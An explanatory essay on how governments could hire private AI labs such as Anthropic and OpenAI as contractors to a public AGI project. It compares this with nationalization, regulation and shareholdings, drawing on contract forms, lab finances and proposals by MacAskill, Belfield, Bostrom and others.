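# Private AI labs as contractors to a public project

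## What it means to work for a public project under contract

A private AI lab works for a public project under contract when one or more governments pay it to develop advanced AI under public direction while it remains a company with its own owners, board and staff. Governments have long obtained weapons and nuclear materials this way. For example, DuPont, a chemical manufacturer, built and ran the wartime plutonium works at Hanford for the US government. In AI the arrangement is still mostly a proposal, although several labs already supply models to the Pentagon.

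Under this proposal, a public project to develop frontier AI would hire frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One government or several would fund and direct the project. One example is the "Manhattan Project-like program" that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged in 2024 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

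### Four courses open to a government

A government that wants frontier AI to serve public ends can absorb a lab, hire it, regulate it, or merely buy its products.

Absorption means that the project takes over a lab's staff, assets and decisions, so that the lab stops being a separate company. Anthropic would be absorbed if its researchers became civil servants and a government department took over its computers. Hastings-Woodhouse analyzes a scenario of this kind, in which the US government centralizes development in one project under its direct control. The state's part in absorption is often called nationalization, which *Soft Nationalization* defines in its traditional sense as bringing private assets under a government's ownership.

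Regulation leaves the lab private and sets conditions on what it does, without making the state its customer. American regulation in 2026 is light. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the executive order of June 2026 rejects licensing and offers labs a voluntary 30-day route for giving the government access to new models before release. A government that only buys from a lab has even less influence. It pays for a subscription or for metered use, on terms close to those any large customer gets.

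Hiring lies between absorption and purchase, with no sharp boundary on either side. The Cairo Review argues that custody of the models, authority over their release and the final say over their use matter more than formal ownership of the company. A contract can transfer some of those rights without changing who owns the company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US executive can also compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense under the Defense Production Act of 1950, though lawyers and officials dispute how far that power would reach in AI. A lab working under a compelled contract, with no chips left for other work, would be nearly absorbed in practice even though it was still formally a contractor.

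Governments may also take shares in AI companies. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating the idea of giving US sovereign funds a 5 percent stake in leading AI companies (cited in Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A small shareholding gives the public part of the profits but no right to set a research program. The US government's 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, for example, came without a board seat (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

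### Forms of public contract

The arrangement closest to absorption is the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility, where the state owns the site, the equipment and usually the output, and a company or university runs it. For example, the US Army owns the Lake City ammunition plant in Missouri, and a private firm makes cartridges there.

The US Energy Department runs most of its laboratories, including Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, through a special form of GOCO agreement called the management and operating contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6* (2026), part of the US government's purchasing rules, describes such contracts as covering work that takes place in a facility the government owns or controls, serves a major program of the agency, and is "wholly or at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business".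 Before signing, officials must ensure that the government will have broad and continuing rights to take part in technical and managerial decisions. They must also review the contract at least every five years, although according to the subpart the government often has little room to replace the contractor. The contractor cannot be given some functions, including exercising regulatory powers and determining basic government policy. For an AI project, this would probably mean that a lab could run the training but officials would have to decide which countries or agencies received the model.

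A prime contractor, by contrast, usually works in its own plants. It answers to the government for a whole program and hires the subcontractors, as Lockheed Martin does for the F-35 fighter. The United States has normally bought arms this way since the early Cold War. By the end of the 1950s, government-operated facilities produced less than a tenth of US defense equipment, according to *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Nicastro 2024). The business is also concentrated. Of the 78 major weapons systems Nicastro counts in the Pentagon's budget papers for fiscal 2024, 58 had at least one of the five largest defense firms as a prime contractor.

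Whoever owns the plant, the parties must settle how the state pays. A cost-reimbursement contract repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee, which is what the contractor earns above those costs. If a lab spends $100 million on a training run and the agreed fee is $6 million, the project pays $106 million; if costs rise to $110 million and the fee is fixed, it pays $116 million. Other versions make the fee move. In an incentive-fee contract, the parties agree a target cost and a formula, of which a simple form is:

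fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

If a contract has a target cost of $100 million, a target fee of $6 million and a contractor's share of 20 percent, an overrun of $10 million cuts the fee by $2 million, to $4 million, and the state bears the other $8 million. Such contracts also set a minimum and a maximum fee, as the National Academies' *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Defense Environmental Cleanup Activities* (2021) explains, so once the fee reaches the minimum, further overruns cost the contractor nothing. In an award-fee contract, officials grade the contractor's performance and use the grade to decide how much of a maximum fee to pay. In 2017 the engineering firm Bechtel earned $3.8 million of a possible $7.9 million award fee for its work on a nuclear waste treatment plant at Hanford.

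A fixed-price contract moves the risk of overrun to the contractor. The National Research Council's *Improving Project Management in the Department of Energy* (1999) judged such contracts generally unsuitable for work with major uncertainties, such as work on a new technology. Training a model larger than any previous one involves major uncertainties, so an AI project would probably have to reimburse its contractors' costs for at least its most experimental work. But the Council found that reimbursement had left neither the Energy Department nor its contractors sufficiently accountable for cost and schedule.

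### Who owns, who directs and who pays

*When to Use (and Not Use) “As a Service”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts government operations by who owns the equipment and who operates it. These two questions are not enough for a frontier lab, because its output and staff are worth as much as its machines.

| | Absorbed lab | GOCO | Prime contractor in its own plant | Seller of a commercial product |
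|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the site | State | State | Contractor | Seller |
| Owner of the equipment | State | State | Mostly the contractor; the state may lend some | Seller |
| Owner of the output | State | Usually the state | State owns what the contractor delivers; the contract divides rights in designs and software | Seller; the state buys the use of it |
| Employer of the staff | State | Contractor | Contractor and its subcontractors | Seller |
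| Who directs the work | The project | State sets the program and can enter technical decisions; contractor manages the daily work | State sets requirements; contractor chooses most methods | Seller |
| Who bears a loss | State | Mostly the state; contractor risks its fee | State if it reimburses costs; contractor if the price is fixed | Seller |

Actual contracts combine terms from different columns. CSIS notes that even when the government both owns and operates a system, the company that built it may keep the intellectual property and with it some control. The allocation of financial risk in the last row can also change. In the 1990s the Energy Department tried to have private firms finance a plant for Hanford's tank waste and sell it the treatment as a service, which should have put the risk on the firms. The department renegotiated the contract after concluding, according to the National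 Research Council, that private finance would cost too much unless the department assumed the financial risk itself. A government that needs the work done may have to bear the loss whatever the contract says about ownership.

### What a frontier lab consists of

The table assumes that a contractor has its own plant, but frontier labs mostly rent theirs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it filed a prospectus for a share sale in October 2026.

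Anthropic's largest expense is compute, meaning the specialized chips, data centers and electric power it needs for training models and serving customers. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion from January to June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment over the same six months, while it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. This reliance on leases may shift, since Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

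For now, a government that absorbed Anthropic would acquire few buildings and large payment commitments. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, which the state would have to honor, renegotiate or break. If the government hired Anthropic instead, the company would keep these obligations. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, observes that Anthropic owes the money even though its customers can leave at any time. This is the seller's position in the table's last column. A long public contract would remove part of that risk for the company.

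The data center owners are a further complication. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. If Anthropic became a prime contractor, its main subcontractors would also be its shareholders and rivals.

Public and commercial work would also share the same machines. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how that compute is divided, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of the total in the first half of 2026. A management and operating contract requires work that is substantially separate from the contractor's other business, so a lab under such a contract would have to reserve some of its chips for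 the public project or use the state's. Even an ordinary cost-reimbursement contract would need a rule for which hours on a shared cluster the public pays for.

Models are fairly easy to hand over but hard to contain, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it given enough computers. A thief who copied Claude's weights could run Claude on other machines without Anthropic's consent. Owning the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a state control over them, since the lab or the company that hosts its computers might keep a copy. A state could also control weights that it doesn't own by keeping the only copies on guarded machines. The risk of theft is one of the standard reasons for involving the state. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation study according to which companies may be unable to stop well-resourced governments from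 stealing weights without help from their own government.

Training code is also a set of files, and a contract can require the lab to deliver it. But a project that received the code and lost access to the lab's current models would lack the tool that maintains it. According to company figures reported by Mint, Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. The lab also has unpublished know-how, such as which experiments failed and which settings keep a large run from collapsing. Much of it exists only in the memory of the staff, who can resign. This know-how is the only lab asset that no form of title secures, and it is the main reason to keep the company's goodwill.

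Last, a contract lets the company keep making its own decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects against its stockholders' profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust without a financial interest generally elects the majority of the board, and the seven founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Under a contract, the board, trust and founders would still decide whether the lab bids, what terms it accepts and whether it renews, whereas absorption would end their role.

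### Running the state's cluster, or training models on its own

An AI lab can do two quite different jobs as a contractor, and the project's powers depend heavily on which one it does.

Suppose first that the project owns a computing cluster and hires a lab to run it, as in the GOCO model. The lab's engineers come to the state's site, bring their training code and start a run. The weights are stored on the state's disks. The project's own guards decide who enters, its technicians can read the logs, and its director can halt the run by cutting the power, even if the lab's management objects. If the project dismisses the lab, the machines and the weights stay, and so do the staff if they agree to work for the next operator. Management and operating contracts normally provide for such a handover. However, the project does not have the same control over know-how or any code that the lab brought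 in under license.

In the second case, the lab uses its own or rented computing capacity to train a model for the project. The project has only the powers named in the contract, which may include a right to inspect, to approve each stage of training, or to receive a copy of the weights at the end. If the lab ignores an instruction, the project can withhold payment or go to court, but it cannot switch anything off. The weights are stored on disks owned by the lab or a cloud company, and the team that trained the model can immediately apply what it learned to a commercial one.

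The second arrangement is faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before that capacity is due to bring in revenue, and a government starting without chips, power or a site would probably wait at least as long. The state also avoids paying for a cluster that might sit idle if the project changed course.

Leasing is an option between the two. The Federal Acquisition Regulation refers to facilities that are government-owned "or -controlled", so a project could plausibly rent a data center from a cloud company, put it under public guard and have a lab's staff run it. During the lease, the project would have most of an owner's powers, subject to whatever the landlord reserved. A project's powers depend more on who controls the machines during training than on who owns the building, so negotiators would do well to settle control first.

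### Several governments as the customer

A single government can sign a contract, send inspectors and change its instructions by itself. Several governments must first agree on who signs and how they will vote on orders to the lab. The signatory may be an international body or one member acting for the rest. "The state" in the table then refers to a group whose members hold shares. Weights are easy to copy, so each member could receive a full set, but every extra copy is another that someone could steal or misuse. The lab is also still governed by the law of its home state, the country where it is incorporated or based. Anthropic, a Delaware corporation with its offices in San Francisco, would remain subject to American law even if a dozen governments paid its fee.

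### Where the views divide

Supporters of hiring the labs, of owning frontier AI publicly and of leaving the labs to the market disagree about these questions in particular:

- How closely can officials direct technical work that the contractor understands better than they do?
- Can a fee reward care about safety as well as speed, or does any fee pull effort toward whatever officials can measure?
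- Could a project dismiss a lab partway through and keep the work going?
- Who should own the weights, code and data, and what may the lab reuse?
- Can a company advise the project impartially while it sells its own models?
- How much of what the public pays for may the contractor carry into its private business?
- If the governments in a joint project disagree, or the home state overrules them, whose orders does the lab follow?

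## The case for hiring the labs

Private companies already have most of what a public AI project would need, including chips, researchers and working models. Supporters of hiring them argue that a government can use these sooner, and with less resistance, by paying the companies than by taking them over. Some want a single government as the customer, and others want several. Two of the best-known accounts are predictions of what Washington will do, not necessarily recommendations.

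### The main proposals

The most detailed plan comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

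Nine countries would found MacAskill's project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The five English-speaking members already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including the choice of lab, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore veto a contractor, but it would need the support of other founders to hire one.

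The project would contract development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants runs this large to attract the companies and to give the project a long lead, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. Members would also agree to stop frontier training outside the project. However, the draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan would let a member train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in training) if the project approved the run and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project would own the resulting models, although a two-thirds vote could pass the rights to a company. To guard against an American takeover, the founders would hold kill switches for the data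 centers and separate parts of the encrypted weights.

MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. It achieved global coverage within five years. Its managing company hired other firms competitively to develop the technology, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

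In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar plan that gives Washington more power. The US government, its allies and the main Western AI and chip companies would form a partnership modeled on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin's subcontractors come from several allied countries and each ally's access depends on how much it contributes. The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others. Belfield concedes that the F-35 program is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

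His partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on money, partners and a site, and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips.
2. They build a cluster with those chips and train one frontier model as a pilot.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat the exercise with each new generation of chips, deciding every year or two whether to continue.
4. The remaining private and national projects join, because chipmakers now sell their newest products to the partnership first, or only to the partnership.
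5. The partnership negotiates monitoring agreements with adversaries such as China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. According to *AGI as National Security*, a reader's notes on the essay, he expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort that Congress would fund, in a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed.

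In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke think that talk of a Manhattan Project for AI is misleading. They expect the US government to tighten its control over the labs step by step as its security worries grow, choosing from thirteen groups of measures. Contracts are one of many, alongside seats on company boards, security clearances for staff and limits on who may buy a model. They reason that the government wants only certain kinds of control, for example over cyberweapons or over sales to China, and can get these without owning a lab. They describe this path without endorsing it.

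### A forecast from 2025

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives numerical estimates for predictions of this kind, drawn from a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and an Energy Department laboratory. The participants first made private estimates, then saw one another's estimates and data on 35 past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and revised. The headline figures are averages of the eleven final answers.

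The question was about AIR-10, an AI that makes leading teams' research on algorithms go ten times faster. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams one week with the system and others ten weeks without recent AI, then having blinded judges compare the results. Participants were to assume that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and also acquired the finished model.

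On average, participants gave a government-led project a 34 percent chance of building the first AIR-10. The policy experts' average was 40 percent and the forecasters' 28 percent. The 34 percent breaks down as follows:

| Form of project | What it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs, public or private | 14% |
| Single contractor | One private lab accepts a contract and does all the work | 9% |
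| Government lab | One lab that the state owns or manages does all the work | 4% |
| Nationalized company | A private lab starts the work and a government lab finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one private lab to do the work | 3% |

The 9 percent for a single contractor understates the chance that the project would hire contractors, because a consortium could also consist entirely of private labs under contract. The workshop also classed Lawrence Livermore as a government lab, although a contractor runs it for the Energy Department. If most consortia would work under contract, hiring accounts for about two-thirds of the 34 percent.

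These numbers are very uncertain. The average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent, and the discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The historical data were also mixed. The government led 78 percent of the very large projects in the sample but only 23 percent of the notable AI developments, and none of the 35 cases involved nationalization.

Events since then look more like Cheng and Katzke's account than Aschenbrenner's. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, as of May 21, 2026, the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. The Cairo Review nevertheless considers the United States already on the path of soft nationalization, citing the 2023 executive order that used the same act to place requirements on developers of powerful models. During a contract dispute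 with Anthropic in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also warned that he could invoke the act. The workshop's forecast runs to 2035, and Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed.

### Speed and staff

If AGI is only a few years away, a government has little time to build its own lab. Four participants quoted in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* said that government labs are far behind the industry in computing power and especially in talent. Contracting with a private lab would let the project start with an experienced team and working code. The argument is weaker if AGI takes longer, because the government could use the time to recruit and train its own people.

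The argument also assumes that the lab would be the bottleneck, but it might be the government. A large contract needs money from Congress, which can be slow to act. Belfield expects a delay even if the companies are willing, because customers would already have ordered the current generation of chips by the time the governments agreed on a plan. MacAskill is drawn more to having a developer that can stop and start than to speed. He accepts that bigger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the benefit outweighs this drawback.

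Supporters also expect that hiring the labs would keep researchers who would refuse to work for the state. One workshop participant thought many employees might resign in protest if the government nationalized their company. Another thought the staff of a company working under compulsion might leave for a foreign competitor. Under a contract, researchers would keep their employer and their shares, which Belfield notes make up much of the pay at AI companies. MacAskill also worries that the best American researchers might be reluctant to join a government project, but he gives this as a reason to make the project international, not to use contractors.

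This argument assumes that researchers object to the state as an employer. They might object more to the conditions of secret work. Belfield describes what protection against foreign intelligence services could involve:

- vetting that covers finances, sexual preferences and drug use
- permission to travel abroad, even to a scientific conference
- windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices
- at many sites, a requirement that staff be citizens

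He expects such rules to severely hurt recruitment and retention and to slow research. A project would need the rules whether its researchers were civil servants or Anthropic employees, so a contract would solve only part of the staffing problem.

### Law, politics and profit

Belfield argues that to nationalize the labs and their parent companies, the US government would have to either pay the market price, which he puts in the trillions of dollars, or expropriate the owners and face strong opposition in the courts and in Congress. He thinks the Defense Production Act would help less than it may seem to, because it mainly lets the government make companies fill its orders before others. Hiring the labs would avoid a court fight over expropriation, since a company that signs a contract willingly has no reason to sue.

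Belfield argues that the companies will take part willingly only if they can profit. Investors already put tens of billions of dollars into frontier AI because they expect a return, and a government would rather draw that money into its project than replace it. Executives hold much of their wealth in shares whose value depends on the company earning money from its models. The stock market also depends on these earnings. Technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 when Belfield wrote, and he doubts that any US government would risk a crash by cutting them off from the gains.

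MacAskill's plan gives the companies less, because the project would own the models and pay the companies for their work, with the chance to buy non-voting shares. A lab that expects to own one of the most valuable products in history might refuse, or agree only because it fears something worse. Workshop participants listed that fear among the reasons a company might volunteer.

The legal argument also covers less than these plans require. A contract binds only the company that signs it, and could not stop a rival from training its own frontier model. To stop rivals, MacAskill's plan would need legislation in each member country, and Belfield's would need control over chip sales. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act's powers over the distribution of materials and facilities might allow the president to monopolize computing resources, which would in effect ban frontier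 training elsewhere. A project that relied on these powers would still be coercing everyone else, even if its contractor took part willingly.

Belfield thinks the era of large nationalizations in the United States is over, and three workshop participants thought the political climate ruled them out. A disaster or a Chinese breakthrough could quickly change this. Even some executives now discuss nationalization openly. In March 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project.

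Belfield compares private development, a national project and the allied partnership he proposes on seven criteria. He ranks the partnership first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility, so the weakness of nationalization does not make an allied project easy. The political argument therefore supports using contracts much more clearly than it supports having several governments as the customer.

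### Competition and the power to refuse

A public project that hires private labs can choose among them and replace one that performs badly. Four workshop participants expected the US government to avoid "picking a winner" and to draw on several companies at once. Two others doubted that such close rivals could work together effectively.

The larger difficulty is keeping the losing bidders in business. If only the project's contractors may train frontier models, a lab that loses the first competition will have no recent experience when it bids in the second, and its best researchers may have moved to the winner by then. Hiring two or three labs for parallel work would preserve some competition but cost much more, since each lab would need its own chips.

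The American arms industry is an unfavorable precedent. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, told about two dozen defense executives to prepare for lasting cuts in military spending. Within a couple of decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the industry had shrunk from dozens of firms to five large ones. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir blames the market's single buyer. In testimony to the Senate, Sankar (2025) argued that the Pentagon's rules had driven innovative companies away and left specialists that were "bloated and uncompetitive". Palantir competes with those specialists, so he has an interest in making this argument. But a public project with exclusive rights to frontier training would also be a single buyer and would face the same danger.

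The last argument is that a private company can act as a check on the state. Civil servants can object to an order, but a company can decline the work, and it has a board, shareholders and other customers to back it. Belfield argues that a government that has to bring companies and allies along would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack in secret, and that this would also reassure its adversaries. In the partnership he proposes, the companies would have no vote, but they could object and always withdraw.

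A threat to withdraw is credible only if the company can survive without the contract. At present the labs can. Dubach estimates that government work provides 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 5 percent of OpenAI's, compared with 92.5 percent of Lockheed Martin's. A contract to build AGI would make the labs more dependent on government revenue, as Lockheed is, especially if they had to stop training frontier models for anyone else. A lab therefore becomes less able to refuse the state as its public contract grows, and would be least able to do so in the exclusive projects that MacAskill and Belfield propose.

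## The case for public ownership and the case for leaving the labs private

A lab that depends on public contracts may lose the ability to refuse the state. Supporters of public ownership fear that the state will instead become too dependent on the lab to refuse it, so they want governments to own and run at least some frontier AI. Others would keep the labs private and have governments regulate them.

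### What supporters of public ownership want

Public ownership can coexist with private labs. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) want the US government to build its own data centers, train its own models and hire its own AI staff alongside private companies, which it would regulate like public utilities. For example, it could bar cloud companies from also developing models, much as American law once barred railroads from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried. Sitaraman and Pascal expect the government to hire contractors when it has to. A later paper by Sitaraman and a colleague lists "outsourced provision" among four common approaches to public AI, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*.

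Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are building something that could cause human extinction or only exaggerating to attract investors. Under a draft bill promoted by Anthropic, he says, regulators would block a model only if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This is a hostile reading, since a threshold for blocking a release does not by itself permit smaller harms. But if the owners are as untrustworthy as Ackerman says, hiring them as contractors would not help.

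### Profit and dependence

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a company's duty to its shareholders can conflict with the national interest. They note that most large American technology companies operate in China, depend on Chinese manufacturing or have tried to enter the Chinese market. A public project can pay a lab to do work that the market neglects, but the lab will still have its other incentives. If the project paid a lab to spend six more months testing a model, the lab would still lose commercial customers to any rival that released first.

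Sitaraman and Pascal also expect AI contracts to repeat the failures of defense contracting, in which the Pentagon keeps hiring the same few firms even though their work runs late and over budget. Lockwood (2024), who has worked on government supercomputing, asks in *A critique of the call for public AI* whether contracting causes these failures or merely accompanies them. In his experience, leading supercomputers arrive late because nobody has built such a machine before. Sitaraman and Pascal cite overruns in contracted work without comparing it with equally difficult work done in-house, so their evidence doesn't show that public ownership would fix the problem.

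Their argument about dependence is better supported. A sole supplier can raise its price or demand concessions, and its leaders can withhold a service over a political disagreement. They cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding Starlink satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack. A government with its own models would have an alternative, so contractors would have to offer better terms. Lockwood doubted that a successful company would ever cut off the government, because companies outlast presidents, and asked when a major technology firm had done so. The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026 makes the worry harder to dismiss.

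### The skill to judge the work

Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that a government that contracts out its technical work gradually loses the people who can judge its quality. They consider even existing public programs too reliant on companies. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, depends partly on contributions from leading AI firms. A private contractor developed and operated the Pentagon's shared platform for building AI models. Harvard's Ash Center, where Pascal is a senior fellow, likewise recommends recruiting technical staff into government to reduce dependence on outsourcing.

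In reply, Lockwood points to the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, which have relied heavily on contractors for their supercomputers for decades. He thinks their record disproves the claim that governments lose skill by outsourcing. He also ridicules the hope of finding "more affordable mission-driven staff", arguing that AI experts will leave once they realize they can earn far more at a company.

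Pay is a bigger problem for a state that wants to build models than for one that wants to check them. Building a frontier model takes a whole lab, while judging a contractor's plans might take a few dozen experts, whom a government could perhaps afford to pay at market rates. A government could employ such a team and still contract out the training, so the argument about skill supports hiring public experts more clearly than it supports public ownership.

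### Security and a single chain of command

The most detailed account of the security problem is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Over a year, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, and toured a large AI data center with some of them. One former operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the site, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris value the facility at $2 billion. The published version withholds the details of this hypothetical attack, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

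Harris and Harris also found that officials often don't know what is happening inside the labs. Some researchers said their employers discouraged them from talking to the government, and that company policy teams filtered the information officials received. Harris and Harris also worry that one or two executives might eventually control a lab's most advanced systems through automated researchers. To prevent this, they suggest a model based on the chain of command for nuclear weapons. A project would decide in advance which orders need several independent approvals and which ones officers on duty can give immediately.

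Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such a chain could work in a project under direct government control. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of each new model. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Warnings could go through a channel like CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. She takes no position on whether centralizing development would be wise.

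A private lab could adopt all of these procedures under a contract, but its board would still be a second source of orders. Sitaraman and Pascal would prefer that public employees in a classified facility be the first to encounter a superintelligent system, partly because the government has long experience of guarding nuclear weapons. But much of that experience comes from contractor-run sites such as Los Alamos. If several governments owned the project, they would have to share command even with no company involved.

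Harris and Harris do not recommend public ownership. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris instead favor a partnership in which the labs do the technical work and the government supervises security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. The government would also pay for these functions directly, because investors have little reason to. Their evidence supports public control of the site and of the most dangerous decisions, which a government-owned, contractor-operated facility could also provide.

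### Who should receive the gains

Supporters of public ownership want the benefits of AI to go to the public. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that public researchers could work on poverty or disease without having to earn a return, and that the government would no longer pay for contractors' profits.

But the state would also bear the costs. Harris and Harris report that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of the US government's discretionary budget. They think a secure national project would cost significantly more than that each year. They would therefore let private investors share in the profits from any model that was safe to sell, which would bring back the shareholders that full public ownership was meant to remove.

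### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product or stop development. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly approximates this model. Anthropic's planned share sale would bring the situation closer to it.

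Investors would need protection from expropriation, so Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. The company could also keep some of its data centers and model weights abroad. As a technical safeguard, several countries could hold keys to the data centers, which would run only while enough of those countries kept approving. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed four approvals, any six countries could shut them down by withholding theirs.

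Bostrom claims different advantages over each of the main public models:

- **A Manhattan Project for AGI** would need enormous state funding and would concentrate power in one government. Under his model the company and the government could each check the other, and foreigners could share the profits, which might weaken their reasons to race.
- **A CERN for AGI**, named after the European physics laboratory, would have trouble keeping secrets with staff from many countries. CERN does not face this problem because fundamental physics needs little secrecy.
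- **An Intelsat for AGI** would take longer to set up, because it needs a treaty, whereas a company can use existing law. Private investors could not buy into it directly either, so fewer influential people would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

He concedes that other countries might see an Intelsat-style body as more legitimate than an American company, and that such a body could spare them American taxes on their share of the profits.

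He also argues that an international project could contract out its work to the labs, but that they may find this less attractive than pursuing AGI on their own. MacAskill proposes offering them much larger training runs to overcome this reluctance.

### Weaknesses of the private model

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people shares an asset equally and everyone else has none of it, then:

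Gini = 1 − p

Americans are about 4.2 percent of humanity, so a national project they shared equally would have a Gini of roughly 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, though he has no direct measurement. The nine countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9 percent of the world's people, so a joint project they shared equally would have a Gini of about 0.91, close to Bostrom's estimate for stocks.

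Keeping data centers and weights abroad to protect them from seizure would also give foreign services more targets for attack and theft. If a model proved dangerous, the host government would also find it harder to stop the machines running in other countries.

Bostrom's case for control without ownership relies on the example of the arms industry. The US government owns no shares in most of its defense contractors, but it directs much of what they do through security clearances, export rules, inspectors in their plants and its position as their main customer. It is only a minor customer of the AI labs, however. A large public contract would change that, so the example also supports hiring the labs as contractors.

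He admits that ordinary regulation may be too slow for AGI. If it is, he would consider placing officials inside the company, creating an oversight board or even forming a public-private partnership. With the officials and board in place, his model would differ from a contract mainly in who pays for the work and who owns the result.

### The White House accord

The United States has tried a much looser form of oversight. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

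The accord covered several rival companies at once and does not require the government to buy anything, but it is voluntary. If an auditor found that a lab was training a dangerous model, the government could not use the accord to stop the run, and it would have no fee to withhold. In Bostrom's model, the government can legally block dangerous work, so the accord would not be enough for him either.

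### Government shareholdings as a middle course

A government could also own part of a lab, as in Sam Altman's idea of 5 percent stakes for US sovereign funds. Bostrom would welcome many governments buying stakes, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country.

Shareholders normally elect the board and vote on major changes such as a merger. They cannot order engineers to stop a training run, read the company's code or take a copy of the weights. A 5 percent stake in Anthropic would give the government little say even over the board, because of the voting powers of the company's trust and founders.

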